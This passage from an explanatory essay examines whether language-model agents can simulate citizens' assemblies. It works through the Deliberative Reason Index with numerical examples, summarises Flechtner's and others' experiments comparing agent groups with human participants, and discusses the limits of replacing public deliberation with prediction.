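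The comparison is not entirely fair, because the real panel heard and questioned experts and had moderators, while the agents read two paragraphs. Jang and colleagues had only the panel's overall results after the first survey, so they could not follow how individual citizens changed their minds, and a stable total may hide many changes in both directions.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

Counting how many people change sides does not show whether they understand one another better. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, therefore used the Deliberative Reason Index, or DRI, which the political scientists Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank several policies. The index compares how far each pair of participants agrees about the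 considerations with how far they agree about the policies:

DRI = 1 − (2 / N) × Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

Here Cᵢ is one person's ratings of the considerations and Pᵢ is her ranking of the policies, while Cⱼ and Pⱼ are the other person's. The sum runs over all N pairs. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if two people put everything in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

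Suppose a day assistant and a night assistant at the care home each rank four considerations and four proposals for the shift change. With four items, Spearman's correlation is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. The day assistant ranks the considerations 1, 2, 3, 4 and the night assistant ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. Each rank differs by one, so the squares add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.6, which means the assistants see the problem in similar ways. They rank the proposals 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 4, 1, 3. The squared differences are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 10, so the correlation is 0 and their preferences among the proposals are uncorrelated.

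During the discussion, the night assistant learns what the proposals would mean in practice and changes her ranking to 1, 3, 2, 4. The correlation for the proposals rises to 0.8. The table shows the effect on the index, with two other cases for comparison:

| | Considerations | Proposals | DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 0.6 | 0 | 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 |
| After the discussion | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
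| They disagree strongly about both | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
| They agree on the proposals for unrelated reasons | 0 | 1 | 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 |

Two people who disagree about nearly everything can thus get a perfect score, as long as their different wishes correspond to their different views of the problem. This suits Benhabib's later position, that a moral conversation should aim at understanding and need not end in consensus. (Flechtner gives the lowest possible score as −1, but his formula allows −3, if two people agree completely on the policies and hold opposite views of the considerations.)

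A weakness of the index is that five copies of the same person would also score 1, because they would agree completely about both lists. Flechtner therefore measured separately how far apart the participants' answers were.

### Assemblies of language models

Flechtner took 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, in which 407 people had answered the questionnaires. He combined them with 11 arrangements of models and three procedures and repeated each combination five times, which made 1,980 runs with five agents each. In a third of the runs, the agents answered the questionnaire twice without any discussion. In the others, they discussed the topic for two rounds, with either brief instructions or detailed advice about good deliberation. With the detailed advice, the results were:

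| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in DRI | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Average distance between participants before the discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Average distance afterwards | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The models scored 2.94 out of 4, averaged over both kinds of instructions, on an automatic rating of how respectfully and reasonably the participants talked. Participants in a European deliberative poll had scored 2.98. But the models' gain on the index was less than a third of the human gain, and its confidence interval just included zero. They improved most on a practical question, what to do about an old bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their scores fell on Swiss health care and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala, where people disagree more about values.

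The agents began with about a third of the diversity of the human groups. Five copies of one model with the same instructions would be expected to differ little, but even groups that combined models from different companies reached only about half the human level. During the discussion, people's positions converged, while the agents' moved slightly apart. This seems to contradict Jang and colleagues, whose evenly divided groups usually ended with a large majority. However, Jang and colleagues had forced the initial division, so their agents may simply have returned to the model's default position. Flechtner's agents started near that position and had little room to converge further.

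Flechtner also tried to create the missing diversity. For three topics, he sorted the real participants into five clusters by their views and wrote a persona for each. The distance between the agents rose to 27.7, well above the human level, partly because a cluster with one member counted as much as a cluster with fourteen. Yet the index did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but no more about the policies, whereas people's views had changed more on the policies. This result is preliminary, since it rests on only 60 discussions. The instructions also told each agent to adopt its viewpoint consistently, which gave it little reason to learn from the others.

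Flechtner, citing Young, acknowledges that the index leaves out power, recognition and forms of communication other than argument. A group of people could score well while ignoring the night assistant, because the index does not measure whether anyone greeted her.

### Voicing a missing perspective

A simulation may be useful without representing a population accurately. In "The Empty Chair" (2025), Suyash Fulay, Dimitra Dimitrakopoulou and Deb Roy tested a program that listened to a students' assembly on making a university campus more sustainable and generated comments that absent people affected by the issue might have made. Participants found that these comments raised points they had not considered and started new discussions, but they doubted that the program could describe the views of underrepresented groups correctly.

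Both reactions seem right. If a simulated cleaner asks who will sort the recycling, the students can see that the question is a good one, but not whether the real cleaners would have asked it. Flechtner objects that such programs depend on a model's ability to weigh considerations as a member of the absent group would, and he finds little evidence of that ability. His objection applies if the students treat the simulated comment as the cleaners' opinion, but it has less force if the comment leads them to talk to the cleaners.

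Jang and colleagues also consider this a more promising use than predicting public opinion. Over three rounds, the average number of different reasons their agents gave rose from 2.3 to 4.1, and most agents gave reasons for both sides. But the available surveys record only opinions, not the arguments behind them, so nobody could check whether real Koreans would give the same reasons. The list might still lack a reason that only someone in an unusual position would give.

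### Models, prompts and topics

Some of these results may depend on the settings the researchers chose. Jang and colleagues switched off the models' "reasoning", in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. With reasoning on, an agent might make better use of its profile. But Flechtner's study included models with reasoning, and they showed the same pattern. He also cites a study by Gustavo Kreia Umbelino and Francesco Veri, who compared 54 models with 526 assembly members on a related test. People did better on average, though more than half of the models did about as well as they did, and the newest reasoning models had no consistent advantage.

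The wording of instructions matters at least as much. Flechtner showed each agent its earlier answers when he asked for new ones after the discussion. Since a one-line reminder was enough to stop agents from changing sides in the Korean debates, this may have discouraged his agents from changing their answers and reduced their gains. Neither study tested models trained specifically to deliberate or to imitate individuals. Park and colleagues did train a smaller model on other participants' interviews and answers, and it reached 75.2 per cent on the General Social Survey, the best result of all their simulations.

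The tests also cover a narrow range of people and topics. The debates concerned Korean policy, Flechtner's assemblies were mostly Western, and Park's participants all spoke English. Only 2.3 per cent of Park's sample had not finished high school, against 10.6 per cent of the target population. The data therefore underrepresent people whom public meetings also tend to miss. The simulations might work equally well for them, but this sample contains too few of them to be sure.

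### What greater accuracy would change

Simulations have improved and will probably keep improving. A minister with an accurate simulation could notice, before a draft rule came into force, that it would burden people she had not thought of. Researchers could try out questions on simulated citizens before putting them to real people.

A simulation can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the people who most need to be heard, so judging it requires knowing whom it gets wrong as well as how often. Of the thousand old people in the earlier example, 40 could not bear to have a relative wash them. A model that predicted that everyone preferred a relative would be correct for 96 per cent of the thousand and wrong for all 40 who needed an exception.

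Even an accurate simulation would not settle who should decide. If a model had predicted the Shin-Kori panel's 59.2 per cent exactly, the government could have saved the expense of the meetings. But the citizens would not have questioned the experts or heard from one another, and the government would have decided against the reactors' opponents on the basis of a forecast. Wang and colleagues quote a warning by the scholar Katrina Geddes that when prediction takes few resources, letting people decide for themselves "will feel increasingly costly". The temptation to replace people's decisions with predictions will grow as simulations improve.

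Researchers also need real people to check whether a simulation is accurate. Every test described here relied on answers already collected from people. When a new issue arises, or people change their minds about an old one, the earlier comparison gives little assurance that the simulation is accurate, and researchers have to ask people again.
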